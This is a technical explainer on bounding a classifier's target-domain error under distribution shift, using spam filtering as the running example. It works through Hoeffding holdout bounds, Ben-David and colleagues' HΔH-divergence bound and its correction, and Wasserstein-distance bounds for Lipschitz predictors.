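# Bounding target error under distribution shift by source error and domain divergence

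## What is being bounded, and why is a source holdout not enough?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital may train a diagnostic model on images from one scanner and then install a different scanner, or an email provider may train a spam filter on current users' mail and then apply it to a new user's. Ordinary learning theory assumes that both sets of data come from the same distribution, and its guarantees no longer hold when they don't. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. Since the mid-2000s, theorists in the field have proved a series of upper bounds on a model's error on the new data, in terms of its error on the old data and some measure of how much the two differ.

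Spam filtering is the field's standard example. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, describe a filter that learns from the mail of many current users and then has to work for a new one. There is reason to hope it will, since people broadly agree on what spam is, but no two people receive the same mix of mail. Bickel and Scheffer, in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, faced this problem while working with a company that ran several million email accounts. Privacy and legal constraints kept them from reading customers' mail, so they could not label it. They had to take their labelled messages from public collections, such as spam sent to decoy addresses and emails released in the Enron trial, none of which looks much like any particular person's inbox.

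### Domains, hypotheses and errors

Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a pair consisting of a distribution D over inputs and a labelling function f that gives each input its label. For the filter, an input x is an email, D gives the probability that each email appears in the inbox, and f(x) is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. f(x) can also lie between 0 and 1. If three in ten readers would call a newsletter spam, f(x) = 0.3 for that newsletter. The source domain, with distribution D_S and labelling function f_S, represents the current users, and the target domain, with D_T and f_T, represents the new user.

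A hypothesis h is a rule that takes any email and returns 0 or 1; in other words, a finished filter. The hypothesis class H is the set of filters among which the learning algorithm chooses, for instance every setting of the weights in a neural network of fixed design. The source error of h is the probability that it gets a source email wrong:

ε_S(h) = E_{x∼D_S} |h(x) − f_S(x)|

The target error ε_T(h) is the same expression with D_T and f_T in place of D_S and f_S. The new user cares only about ε_T(h), but nearly everything the provider can easily measure concerns ε_S(h).

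### What a holdout gives when nothing shifts

To estimate ε_S(h), the provider sets aside some labelled source emails before training, called a source holdout, and afterwards counts the filter's mistakes on them. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains why the count is reliable. The held-out emails played no part in choosing the filter, so testing the filter on each one is like an independent toss of the same biased coin, which comes up "wrong" with probability exactly ε_S(h). Estimating the error is therefore the same as estimating the coin's bias.

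Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of independent bounded quantities, settles how many tosses are enough. Write ε̂_S(h) for the fraction of mistakes on n held-out emails. For any margin t,

Pr( |ε̂_S(h) − ε_S(h)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of a misleading sample that one is willing to accept, and solve for the margin:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

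With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. If a filter gets 200 of 10,000 held-out emails wrong, its source error is therefore between roughly 0.6% and 3.4%, with 95% confidence. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives this "hold-out bound" directly from the inequality. The derivation uses no property of the filter, so the margin is the same for a threshold on a single number as for a network with a billion weights.

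*Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (2019) also fixes the margin t and solves for the sample size, which is ln(2/δ)/(2t²). A margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 labelled emails, and half a point takes four times as many. These figures are cautious because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, and a filter that errs 2% of the time has a much smaller one.

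The coin picture no longer applies if the provider uses the holdout to choose the filter. Suppose it trains 100 filters and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes on the held-out emails. Each filter's holdout error is an unbiased estimate before the selection, but the chosen filter's holdout error tends to be lower than its true error, because it was chosen partly by luck. Seldin recommends fresh data for the final estimate. Alternatively, the provider can keep the same holdout and use a wider margin. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives a bound for a finite class that adds ln|H| to ln(2/δ) under the square root, where |H| is the number of candidates. For 100 candidates, the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

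Most useful classes are infinite, so their size is usually measured by VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension instead of by counting members. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider the class of filters that call an email spam if its number of links exceeds some threshold. A single email can be labeled spam or legitimate, depending on the threshold. But given two emails, no threshold can label the one with fewer links spam and the one with more links legitimate, so the class has VC dimension 1. A richer class has more ways to fit a sample by chance, and bounds that must hold for every filter in the class at once get looser as the VC dimension rises.

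### Where the argument breaks

Now the new user's mail arrives. The gap between the error that the provider measured and the error that this user will meet has two parts:

ε_T(h) − ε̂_S(h) = [ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)] + [ε_S(h) − ε̂_S(h)]

Hoeffding's inequality controls the second bracket, and a larger holdout shrinks it. The first bracket does not depend on n. As Kouw and Loog point out, the inequality limits how far an average strays from its own expectation, and the target error is a different expectation. A million source emails would pin down ε_S(h) to within 0.14 percentage points but would not change the first bracket.

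A source holdout can be useless for predicting target error. Suppose that none of the current users receives mail in German, and that two filters agree on all non-German mail, but one marks every German message as spam and the other marks every German message as legitimate. The filters get identical scores on any source holdout, however large. For a new user whose mail is all in German, their error rates add up to 1, so at least one filter is wrong at least half the time.

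Measured failures can be nearly as bad. In *A review of spam email detection*, Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) trained filters on each of five public email collections and tested every filter on all five. The table gives the error rates of two of these filters, both support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) that use weighted word counts.

| Tested on | Error when trained on Ling-Spam | Error when trained on CSDMC |
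|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 0.48% | 45.28% |
| SpamAssassin | 30.89% | 1.36% |
| Enron-Spam | 19.08% | 27.24% |
| TREC07 | 30.48% | 16.76% |
| CSDMC | 30.00% | 0.96% |

The figures for a filter on its own collection come from cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves in turn as the holdout. Both filters err on less than 1% of their own mail. The CSDMC filter is almost as good on SpamAssassin, probably because both collections draw on messages from public forums. On Ling-Spam, which comes from a mailing list for linguists, it makes far more mistakes than a filter that lets everything through, which would err only on the 16.6% of that mail that is spam. The CSDMC filter's source error is 0.96% in both cases, so nobody could have told from it which result to expect.

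These are old collections and simple filters, and the drop can be smaller. The F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of the detector in *AURA* (2026) fell from 0.986 on familiar mail to between 0.944 and 0.950 on mail from elsewhere. The same paper cites a fall from 0.968 to 0.888 for Gmail's spam filter on messages that a language model had reworded. A loss of four points is a much smaller problem than a loss of forty, but we need target data to tell which we face.

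### Three ways for the data to shift

Public email collections tend to differ in several ways at once. Theorists separate these differences by asking which part of the joint distribution of emails x and labels y has changed. That distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the label given the input, does not. For example, the new user might be an architect whose mail is full of planning applications, but who would sort any given message just as the current users would. Bickel and Scheffer make this assumption when they call the concept of spam "consensual". *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which somebody copies the settings of an office spam filter to a private mailbox. The filter has learned only from professional mail, so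 it marks messages from friends as spam.

Label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, is a change in the proportions of the labels, p(y), while spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. The new user once published an address on a website and now gets two spam messages for every real one. Such differences are realistic, since the share of spam in the five collections of Jáñez-Martino and colleagues ranges from 17% to 67%. Suppose a filter misses 10% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail. Its error is 2.5% in an inbox with 17% spam and 7.0% in an inbox with 67%, although the filter and the spam are the same in both.

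Label shift differs from covariate shift because it changes the best guess about ambiguous emails. An email that is equally typical of spam and legitimate mail has a 17% chance of being spam in one inbox and a 67% chance in the other.

The labelling rule may also change, which is often called concept shift. The new user works in marketing and wants the promotional newsletters that everybody else reports as spam. This inbox could contain exactly the same emails as those of the current users, so no comparison of the emails alone would reveal that the filter is wrong about every newsletter.

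*Available Guardrails* (2026) illustrates the contrast with classifiers that decline to answer when unsure. When the label proportions shifted, precision fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting brought it back to 0.935, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of the queries. When the labels changed but the inputs did not, reweighting by input density could not help. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time with 2,000 probes.

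Ben-David and colleagues' definition of a domain covers all of these, since both D and f may differ between source and target. This generality is a strength of their approach, but it also means they cannot guarantee a low target error without a further condition on how the two labelling functions relate.

### What the provider has from the new user

A provider seldom knows which kind of shift it faces, and what it can find out depends on the data it has from the target domain.

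An email filter may have no target samples, as when it has to work on a new account with an empty inbox. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term domain generalisation for building models without target samples, and reserves domain adaptation for cases where target samples exist.

Some weeks later the provider has unlabelled mail from the target users. Bickel and Scheffer faced this situation, with users who were not prepared to tag their own spam. Entrants in a 2006 research competition also had to train personal filters without labelled messages from the people who would use them (KDnuggets, 2006). The problem is still common outside email. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, observe that labels for deployed models often arrive late or never, so practitioners watch for shifts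 in the inputs instead. They add that detecting such a shift does not reveal how it affects the model.

Once the new user begins to mark messages, the provider has some labelled target samples, but only a few at first. Fifty labelled emails give a Hoeffding margin of 19 percentage points. The sample may also be biased, because a user cannot mark a message that an earlier filter deleted before anyone saw it. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem of selective labels together with covariate shift. They show how to estimate target error before deployment, but only under assumptions about how labels go missing and what stays the same between the domains.

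If the provider had 10,000 labelled emails drawn at random from the new user's mail, it would need no theory of adaptation. Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged to such a labelled target holdout and gives ε_T(h) to within 1.4 points, whatever has shifted. The bounds matter when the provider has no such holdout, because labels are expensive, nobody is allowed to read the mail, or the provider must decide about the filter before the user has received any mail. The provider can still measure the source error well, but it has to limit the difference ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) by other means. Ben-David and colleagues limit it using a divergence between the two distributions of emails and a term for how well any single filter could serve both sets of users.

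## How do Ben-David and coauthors bound target error?

Ben-David and colleagues begin with a bound that needs no hypothesis class. Pick any set B of emails, for example all those that mention a bank, and compare its probability in the current users' mail with its probability in the new user's mail. The L1 divergence, or variation divergence, is twice the largest difference that any choice of B can produce:

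d₁(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_B | Pr_S[B] − Pr_T[B] |

Here Pr_S and Pr_T are probabilities under D_S and D_T, and "sup" (supremum) means the largest value or, if there is no largest, the limit that the values approach. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no emails in common. For every hypothesis h,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

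The last term is the average difference between the two labelling functions over source mail or target mail, whichever average is smaller. For the marketing employee who wants newsletters, this term is 0.1 if newsletters make up 10% of everyone's mail and the users label the rest the same way.

We can prove the bound by changing the labels first and then the mail. If the new user relabelled all of the current users' mail, the error of h would change by at most E_S|f_S − f_T|. If we then replaced that mail with the new user's mail, keeping the new user's labels, only the weights of the emails would change. Each email contributes an error between 0 and 1, so the average would move by at most the total change in weight, which is d₁. Taking the two steps in the opposite order gives the same result with E_T in place of E_S, so we can use the smaller of the two bounds.

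### Two problems with the L1 divergence

The provider cannot estimate d₁ from samples. Suppose it collects 10,000 unlabelled emails from the source and 10,000 from the target, and no email appears in both samples. Let B be the set of the 10,000 target emails. B contains all of the target sample and none of the source sample, so the estimated divergence is 2, the maximum. The estimate would be the same if both samples had come from the same users.

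In *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) cite a result by Batu and coauthors about inputs that can take n different values. Every test will very probably fail to distinguish some pairs of distributions with a divergence of at least 1/3, unless the sample size grows at least in proportion to n^(2/3). For inputs with infinitely many possible values, such as real numbers, no fixed sample size is enough.

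The L1 divergence also counts differences that could not cause errors for any model in H. Kifer and colleagues give the example of two distributions that differ only on real numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. For instance, one may be uniform on [0, 1] and the other uniform on the same interval with those numbers excluded. The set of these numbers has probability 0.1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, so d₁ = 0.2. Yet the ninth decimal has almost no effect on the error rate of a filter that compares a score with a threshold.

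### Divergence relative to a hypothesis class

Kifer and colleagues wanted to detect changes in a stream of data, such as the measured strengths of metal beams leaving a factory. They took the supremum over a smaller collection of sets, A, chosen in advance because changes in them matter to the user, and called the result the A-distance. Someone monitoring pollution across a region might choose all rectangles or circles on the map. If the data are single numbers and A contains all sets of the form "less than x", the A-distance is, apart from a factor of two, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a classical measure of the difference between two samples.

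For a classifier, the hypothesis class itself supplies a collection of sets, since each filter picks out the emails that it marks as spam. The resulting A-distance is the H-divergence:

d_H(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_{h∈H} | Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1] |

If some filter in H marks 20% of the current users' mail and 50% of the new user's, d_H is at least 0.6. It can never exceed d₁, because it takes the largest difference over fewer sets. If H has finite VC dimension, one can also estimate d_H from unlabelled mail.

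Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, used this divergence in their first bound, from 2006. They assumed a single labelling function for both domains, and they needed one more quantity. Let h* be the hypothesis in H with the smallest sum of source and target error. That sum is the joint error:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = min_{h∈H} [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ]

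Without its finite-sample terms, the 2006 theorem was ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_H(D_S, D_T) + λ for every h in H. A small example shows that this bound is false.

Let H contain just two filters. The link filter marks messages with a link as spam, and the attachment filter marks messages with an attachment as spam. Half of the current users' messages have both a link and an attachment, and half have neither. Half of the new user's messages have only a link, and half have only an attachment. Everyone agrees that messages with links are spam and other messages are not.

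Each filter marks exactly half of the mail in each domain, so d_H = 0. The link filter is always correct, so λ = 0. The attachment filter is also correct on all source mail, because links and attachments always occur together there. The 2006 theorem therefore implies that the attachment filter's target error is 0, but it misclassifies every message the new user receives.

The proof incorrectly used d_H to bound how much the probability that h and h* disagree can change from source to target. d_H only bounds changes in the probability of sets that a single filter marks, and the set on which two filters disagree is usually not one of those. In the example, the filters never disagree on source mail and always disagree on target mail.

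Three of the four authors corrected this the following year. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, restate the theorem with what they call "a small correction", and note that the earlier paper "incorrectly stated this inequality". The 2010 paper uses the corrected version. It replaces H with the symmetric difference class HΔH, which has one member for each pair of hypotheses in H:

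g(x) = h(x) ⊕ h′(x)

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so g(x) is 1 if h and h′ give x different labels and 0 if they agree. Applying the definition of the H-divergence to this new class gives the HΔH-divergence:

d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_{h,h′∈H} | Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

For the link and attachment filters, the rate of disagreement goes from 0 to 1, so d_HΔH = 2.

### The proof, line by line

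The corrected bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ  for every h in H.

ε_S(h, h′) is the probability that h and h′ disagree on a source email, and ε_T(h, h′) is the same probability for a target email. The proof uses a triangle inequality. Within one domain, the disagreement between two rules is at most the sum of their disagreements with any third rule. This is because, when two filters give an email different labels, any third filter must disagree with at least one of them. The inequality also holds when one of the rules is a labelling function with fractional values.

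Start with the target domain and apply the triangle inequality to h, f_T and h*:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

The new user's labels now appear only in the error of h*. The other term compares two filters with each other. Add and subtract their disagreement on source mail:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + | ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*) |

The divergence enters at this point. Both h and h* belong to H, and d_HΔH is twice the largest change in disagreement for any pair in H, so the last term is at most half of d_HΔH:

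ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

Apply the triangle inequality again, this time in the source domain to h, h* and f_S. This replaces ε_S(h, h*) with the source errors of the two filters:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

The two errors of h* add up to λ, which completes the proof.

Only the third line moves from one domain to the other, by comparing two filters on emails. This comparison needs no labels, so unlabelled target mail is useful here. The bound still depends on the target labels through λ.

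The same argument works with source and target exchanged, so the two errors differ by at most ½ d_HΔH + λ. An observed difference is therefore a lower bound on this sum. For example, the filter trained on CSDMC had an error rate about 44 percentage points higher on Ling-Spam than on its own collection, so for any class that contains this filter, ½ d_HΔH + λ must be at least about 0.44 for these two collections. We cannot tell from the error rates how much each term contributes.

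Everything in the inequality is a property of the two domains and the class H. It involves no samples, so it has no confidence level. Zhao (2026) states the theorem in this form in *From Approximation to Emergence*. In the 2010 paper, this form is the second-to-last line of a proof, and the numbered theorem includes a margin for estimating the divergence from unlabelled samples. Since the inequality holds for all members of H at once, it applies to the provider's filter regardless of the algorithm used to choose it.

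### The factor of two

Papers define these divergences in two ways. Ben-David, Kifer, Blitzer and Zhao put a 2 in front of the supremum, so the divergence ranges from 0 to 2 and the bound contains half of it. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2* of a short course on transfer learning, leave out the 2, so their divergence ranges from 0 to 1 and their bound contains all of it. The two inequalities are identical, but combining one convention's divergence with the other's bound makes the divergence term wrong by a factor of two.

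The factor of 2 is easy to get wrong. Kifer and colleagues include it in their definition of the total variation distance but give the range as 0 to 1, which is the range without it. Redko and colleagues write that the discrepancy distance, a generalisation to other measures of error, equals half the HΔH-divergence for classification, while Feng and Tian write that it equals the full divergence. Both of these statements are correct under the definitions their papers use.

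### A worked example

Suppose each email has a numerical score x, and H contains all filters that mark an email as spam if x is above some threshold. The current users' scores are uniform on [0, 1], and the new user's scores are uniform on [0.2, 1.2]. The true threshold is 0.5 in both domains, but the provider has learned a threshold of 0.6.

The learned filter misclassifies emails with scores between 0.5 and 0.6. These make up a tenth of the mail in each domain, so ε_S = ε_T = 0.1. The filter with threshold 0.5 makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ = 0.

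Two threshold filters disagree on the emails whose scores lie between their thresholds, so we find the divergence by looking for the interval whose probability changes most from source to target. The distributions are the same between 0.2 and 1, so only the ends matter. The interval from 0 to 0.2 has probability 0.2 in the source and 0 in the target, and the interval from 1 to 1.2 has probability 0 in the source and 0.2 in the target. For an interval that covers both ends, these changes cancel. The largest change is 0.2, which gives d_HΔH = 0.4 and ½ d_HΔH = 0.2. The bound on target error is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3, three times the true value.

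The L1 divergence is also 0.4, because no set of any shape changes in probability by more than 0.2. The first bound in the 2010 paper includes all of d₁, so it gives 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. The table also shows the results for two other filters.

| Threshold | Source error | Target error | Bound with ½ d_HΔH | Bound with d₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
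| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A threshold of 1.2 lets every message through. Its target error is exactly 0.7, so the HΔH bound cannot be lowered for this filter. Because the bound holds for the whole class at once, the same allowance of 0.2 applies to every other threshold, even those, like 0.6, whose error is the same in both domains.

The improvement from 0.5 to 0.3 comes from halving the divergence, not from using H, since the two divergences are equal here. Feng and Tian prove the L1 bound with half of d₁, because a filter's mistakes form a single set and no set's probability can change by more than half of d₁. With that constant, the L1 bound is also 0.3. Since d_H is also 0.4 in this example, the 2006 formula gives 0.5, so that formula can be larger than necessary as well as too small.

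The ninth-decimal example shows the benefit of using H. The source is uniform on [0, 1], and the target is uniform on the numbers in [0, 1] whose ninth decimal digit is not 5. The true threshold is still 0.5 and the learned one is still 0.6. No interval's probability differs between source and target by more than one billionth, so the HΔH bound is 0.100000001, almost exactly the true target error of 0.1. The L1 bound is 0.3, or 0.2 with the better constant.

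### What the joint error contains

λ is often described as the part of the bound that deals with changes in the labelling rule. It does cover those. If the marketing employee's mail has the same distribution as everyone else's and newsletters make up 10% of it, then d_HΔH = 0, but every filter must be wrong about each newsletter in one domain or the other. So λ is at least 0.1. In this case the bound can even be exact: a filter that is perfect for the current users has a target error of 0.1.

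But λ can also be large when the labelling rule is the same in both domains. In the threshold filter example, suppose that emails are spam if their scores are between 0.5 and 1.1. The current users' scores stop at 1, so a threshold of 0.5 is perfect for them. For the new user, that filter wrongly marks everything above 1.1 as spam, which is a tenth of the mail. No other threshold has a lower combined error across the two domains, so λ = 0.1. This problem can't be detected from the source labels, however many there are, because a threshold of 0.5 fits them perfectly.

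The 2006 paper contains a general version of this point. In ordinary learning theory, if H fits the true rule poorly, every hypothesis in H makes many errors on a large training sample, so the poor fit can be detected. In domain adaptation, the true rule can agree with some hypothesis in H throughout the source and still be far from every hypothesis in H on the target. Ben-David and colleagues thought that such cases would not occur in realistic problems if H was "sufficiently rich", but this is an assumption about the world that nothing in the theorem supports.

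λ also includes errors that have nothing to do with the shift. Suppose that the two domains are identical and that the best filter in H errs on 5% of mail, perhaps because readers disagree about what counts as spam. Then λ = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The bound for that filter is 0.15, although its target error is obviously 0.05. Feng and Tian note this factor of three, and observe that the L1 bound does not have it. There, one term measures the change in the mail and another the change in the labels, and both vanish if nothing changes.

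A large λ also doesn't imply that the source data are useless, because λ measures whether one unchanged filter can work well in both domains. Blitzer and colleagues imagine a target whose labels are all the opposite of the source's. If the mail is the same in both domains, λ = 1, and a filter trained on source data will do badly on the target. But someone who knew the labels were reversed could turn an excellent source filter into an excellent target filter by inverting its output.

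The proof would work with any member of H in place of h*, and the usual choice simply makes the bound as small as possible. Feng and Tian use the filter with the lowest target error instead; call it h_T. Suppose that the provider has found the filter ĥ with the lowest source error in H. Then ε_S(ĥ) can be no greater than ε_S(h_T), and the bound becomes

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + 2 ε_S(h_T) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

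This version compares the provider's filter with the best filter the provider could have chosen for the new user. Training on the current users' mail instead of the new user's adds little error if the divergence is low and the new user's best filter would also have worked well for the current users.

### The effect of a richer class

If the provider adds filters to H, λ cannot rise, because it is a minimum over more candidates, and the divergence cannot fall, because it is a maximum over more pairs. The provider wants both to be small, but a larger H can reduce λ and increase the divergence.

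The link and attachment filters give an extreme case. Suppose H contains only the attachment filter. A filter never disagrees with itself, so the divergence is 0, and λ is the sum of its source and target errors, 0 + 1 = 1. Adding the link filter reduces λ to 0 and raises ½ d_HΔH to 1. The bound on the attachment filter's target error is 1 in both cases.

If H contains only one rule h, the bound is useless, as Redko and colleagues show in a comparison with later work. The divergence is zero and λ = ε_S(h) + ε_T(h), so the target error is bounded by itself plus twice the source error. If H contains every possible rule, any set of emails is the disagreement set of some pair of rules, so d_HΔH equals d₁ and is just as hard to estimate.

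Between these extremes, a decrease in λ need not come with an equal increase in the divergence term. In the example where spam has scores between 0.5 and 1.1, the provider could add filters that mark all emails within a chosen range. λ would fall from 0.1 to 0, while the divergence would stay at 0.4 because it already equals d₁, its maximum. For the filter with threshold 0.5, the bound would improve from 0.3 to 0.2.

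More often, a richer class makes the domains easier to separate. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with intermingled source and target points that a linear classifier cannot tell apart but a nonlinear one largely can. The divergence between the same two samples is therefore low for the linear class and high for the nonlinear one.

In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in financial news, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. Linear classifiers that used all three million features of the text could separate the two kinds of writing almost perfectly, with an estimated H-divergence of 1.796 out of 2. When the researchers compressed the features into 200 random combinations, which leaves a far smaller set of possible classifiers, the estimate fell to 0.223. But the smaller set could no longer fit the financial news well. The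 training loss rose from 0.003 to 0.254, and the error on the biomedical abstracts rose from 25.3% to 56.1%.

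## What changes when divergence is measured by the Wasserstein distance?

The L1 and HΔH divergences depend only on how much probability the two distributions assign to sets of emails, not on how similar the emails are. If source and target have no emails in common, d₁ is 2 whether every target email differs from some source email by a comma or the two groups of users write in different languages. With a rich enough hypothesis class, the same is true of d_HΔH. The Wasserstein distance starts from a distance ρ(x, x′) between individual inputs and measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

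### Transport cost

A transport plan γ specifies how much probability to carry from each source input x to each target input x′. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs (x, x′) in which x follows D_S and x′ follows D_T. The Wasserstein distance of order 1, or earth mover's distance, is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

W₁(D_S, D_T) = inf_γ E_{(x,x′)∼γ} ρ(x, x′)

Here "inf" (infimum) means the smallest value or, if there is none, the limit that the values approach from above.

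In the threshold example, the current users' scores are uniform on [0, 1] and the new user's are uniform on [0.2, 1.2]. One plan raises every score by 0.2, so the average distance moved is 0.2. Another leaves the shared part in place and moves the probability between 0 and 0.2 to the interval from 1 to 1.2. That moves a fifth of the probability a distance of 1, so the average is also 0.2. The average distance moved is always at least the change in the mean score, which rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so no plan can have a smaller average and W₁ = 0.2.

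If the new user's scores were uniform on [2, 3], W₁ would be 2, and if they were uniform on [100, 101], it would be 100. In both cases d₁ would be 2, its maximum. W₁ has no fixed maximum, and it depends on the units of ρ, so expressing the scores as percentages would multiply it by 100.

### The dual form

A function f is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·ρ(x, x′) for every pair of inputs, so that its output never changes by more than L per unit of distance. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem gives a second formula for W₁, known as the dual form:

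W₁(D_S, D_T) = sup_{f is 1-Lipschitz} | E_S f(x) − E_T f(x) |

A 1-Lipschitz function changes by at most r between points a distance r apart, so its averages under the two distributions cannot differ by more than the average distance any transport plan moves probability. By the theorem, the largest such difference equals the smallest such average distance. In the example, f(x) = x attains this value.

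The dual form makes W₁ easier to compare with other divergences. As *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* (2023) explains, replacing the 1-Lipschitz functions in this formula with all functions between −1 and 1 gives the total variation norm, which is d₁. The HΔH-divergence has the same form, but uses functions that mark where two filters disagree. To bound target error, the class of functions has to include the disagreement between two predictors.

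### A bound for Lipschitz predictors

*Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound on target error that uses the Wasserstein distance, for predictors whose output is any number between 0 and 1. The error is still the average of |h(x) − f(x)|. The proof assumes that every h in H is K-Lipschitz with the same K.

The new step is to show that the disagreement |h − h′| is 2K-Lipschitz. When x changes to x′, h and h′ each change by at most K·ρ(x, x′). In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so the gap between them changes by at most 2K·ρ(x, x′). Dividing |h − h′| by 2K gives a 1-Lipschitz function, and the dual form then limits how much its average can differ between the domains:

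ε_T(h, h′) ≤ ε_S(h, h′) + 2K·W₁(D_S, D_T)

Using this in place of the divergence step in Ben-David and colleagues' proof gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K·W₁(D_S, D_T) + λ  for every h in H.

The units cancel, because multiplying all distances by 100 multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 100 and divides K by 100. The labelling functions need not be Lipschitz, since the proof only compares predictors across domains. Shen and colleagues assume that both domains share one labelling function, but the proof also works if each domain has its own. λ is now the smallest joint error of any K-Lipschitz predictor.

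Shen and colleagues concede that the Lipschitz assumption may look too restrictive, but reply that neural networks consist of linear maps and activation functions that are all Lipschitz, and that regularising the weights keeps K from getting too large. Such networks are indeed Lipschitz, but this only shows that some K exists. A network's Lipschitz constant can be as large as the product of its layers' constants, so K can reach 1,024 with ten layers that each at most double distances.

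The constant also depends on ρ, and it is not obvious which ρ to choose for inputs like emails. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) applies the bound to networks whose inputs are sets. Networks that average over a set's elements and networks that take the maximum over them are both Lipschitz, but with respect to different distances between sets.

### Two examples

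For the shifted scores, the divergence term is 2K × 0.2 = 0.4K. When K is above 2.5, this term exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous. The bound does not apply to the threshold filters, because a hard threshold jumps from 0 to 1 over no distance and so is not K-Lipschitz for any K.

We can replace the threshold with a ramp. If K is at least 1, the K-Lipschitz predictor closest to the correct threshold of 0.5 rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 1/K centred on 0.5. Its source error is 1/(4K). Lowering K therefore increases the source error and λ but reduces the divergence term. The three terms add up to more than 1 for every K, whereas the HΔH bound for the hard threshold at 0.5 is 0.2.

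The Wasserstein term is so large here because it allows |h − h′| to keep rising at rate 2K over the whole range of scores. But both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so |h − h′| does too, and its average can't change by more than ½ d₁ = 0.2 between the domains. The Wasserstein term is smaller than 0.2 only if K is below 0.5.

In other cases W₁ is far better. Suppose each email has two scores. The first is uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, and emails are spam if it is above 0.5. The second is 0 for all current users, but the new user's mail server adds 0.01 to it. The source and target points never overlap, so d₁ = 2, but W₁ is only 0.01. Suppose also that H contains a filter that marks exactly the emails whose second score is above 0.005 and a filter that marks nothing. These two filters disagree on all of the target mail and none of the source mail, so ½ d_HΔH = 1 and the HΔH bound is vacuous.

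The table compares the Wasserstein bounds for the two examples, in each case for the ramp with the lowest source error.

| K | Source error | Bound, scores shifted by 0.2 | Bound, clouds 0.01 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| 1.3 | 0.19 | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.53 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 4.08 | 0.28 |

A predictor that completely separated the two clouds would have to go from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, which requires K = 100. The bound in the last column can be small because limiting K excludes such a predictor.

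Both columns fall and then rise. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) notes the same conflict in a related bound for models trained on artificial data. In that bound, the excess error is at most a constant times the square root of a sum that includes W₁ multiplied by a Lipschitz constant L. Lowering L raises the error of the best available model, so the bound may be U-shaped. The paper favors another of its bounds in practice because two steps in the proof of the Lipschitz bound are very pessimistic.

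### The kernel version

*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016) gives an earlier Wasserstein bound with different assumptions. The bound uses a kernel, a measure of similarity k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of two vectors φ(x) and φ(x′), which may have infinitely many coordinates. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space is the set of functions of the form f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, the inner product of φ(x) with a fixed vector. The length of that vector, ‖f‖, is the function's norm.

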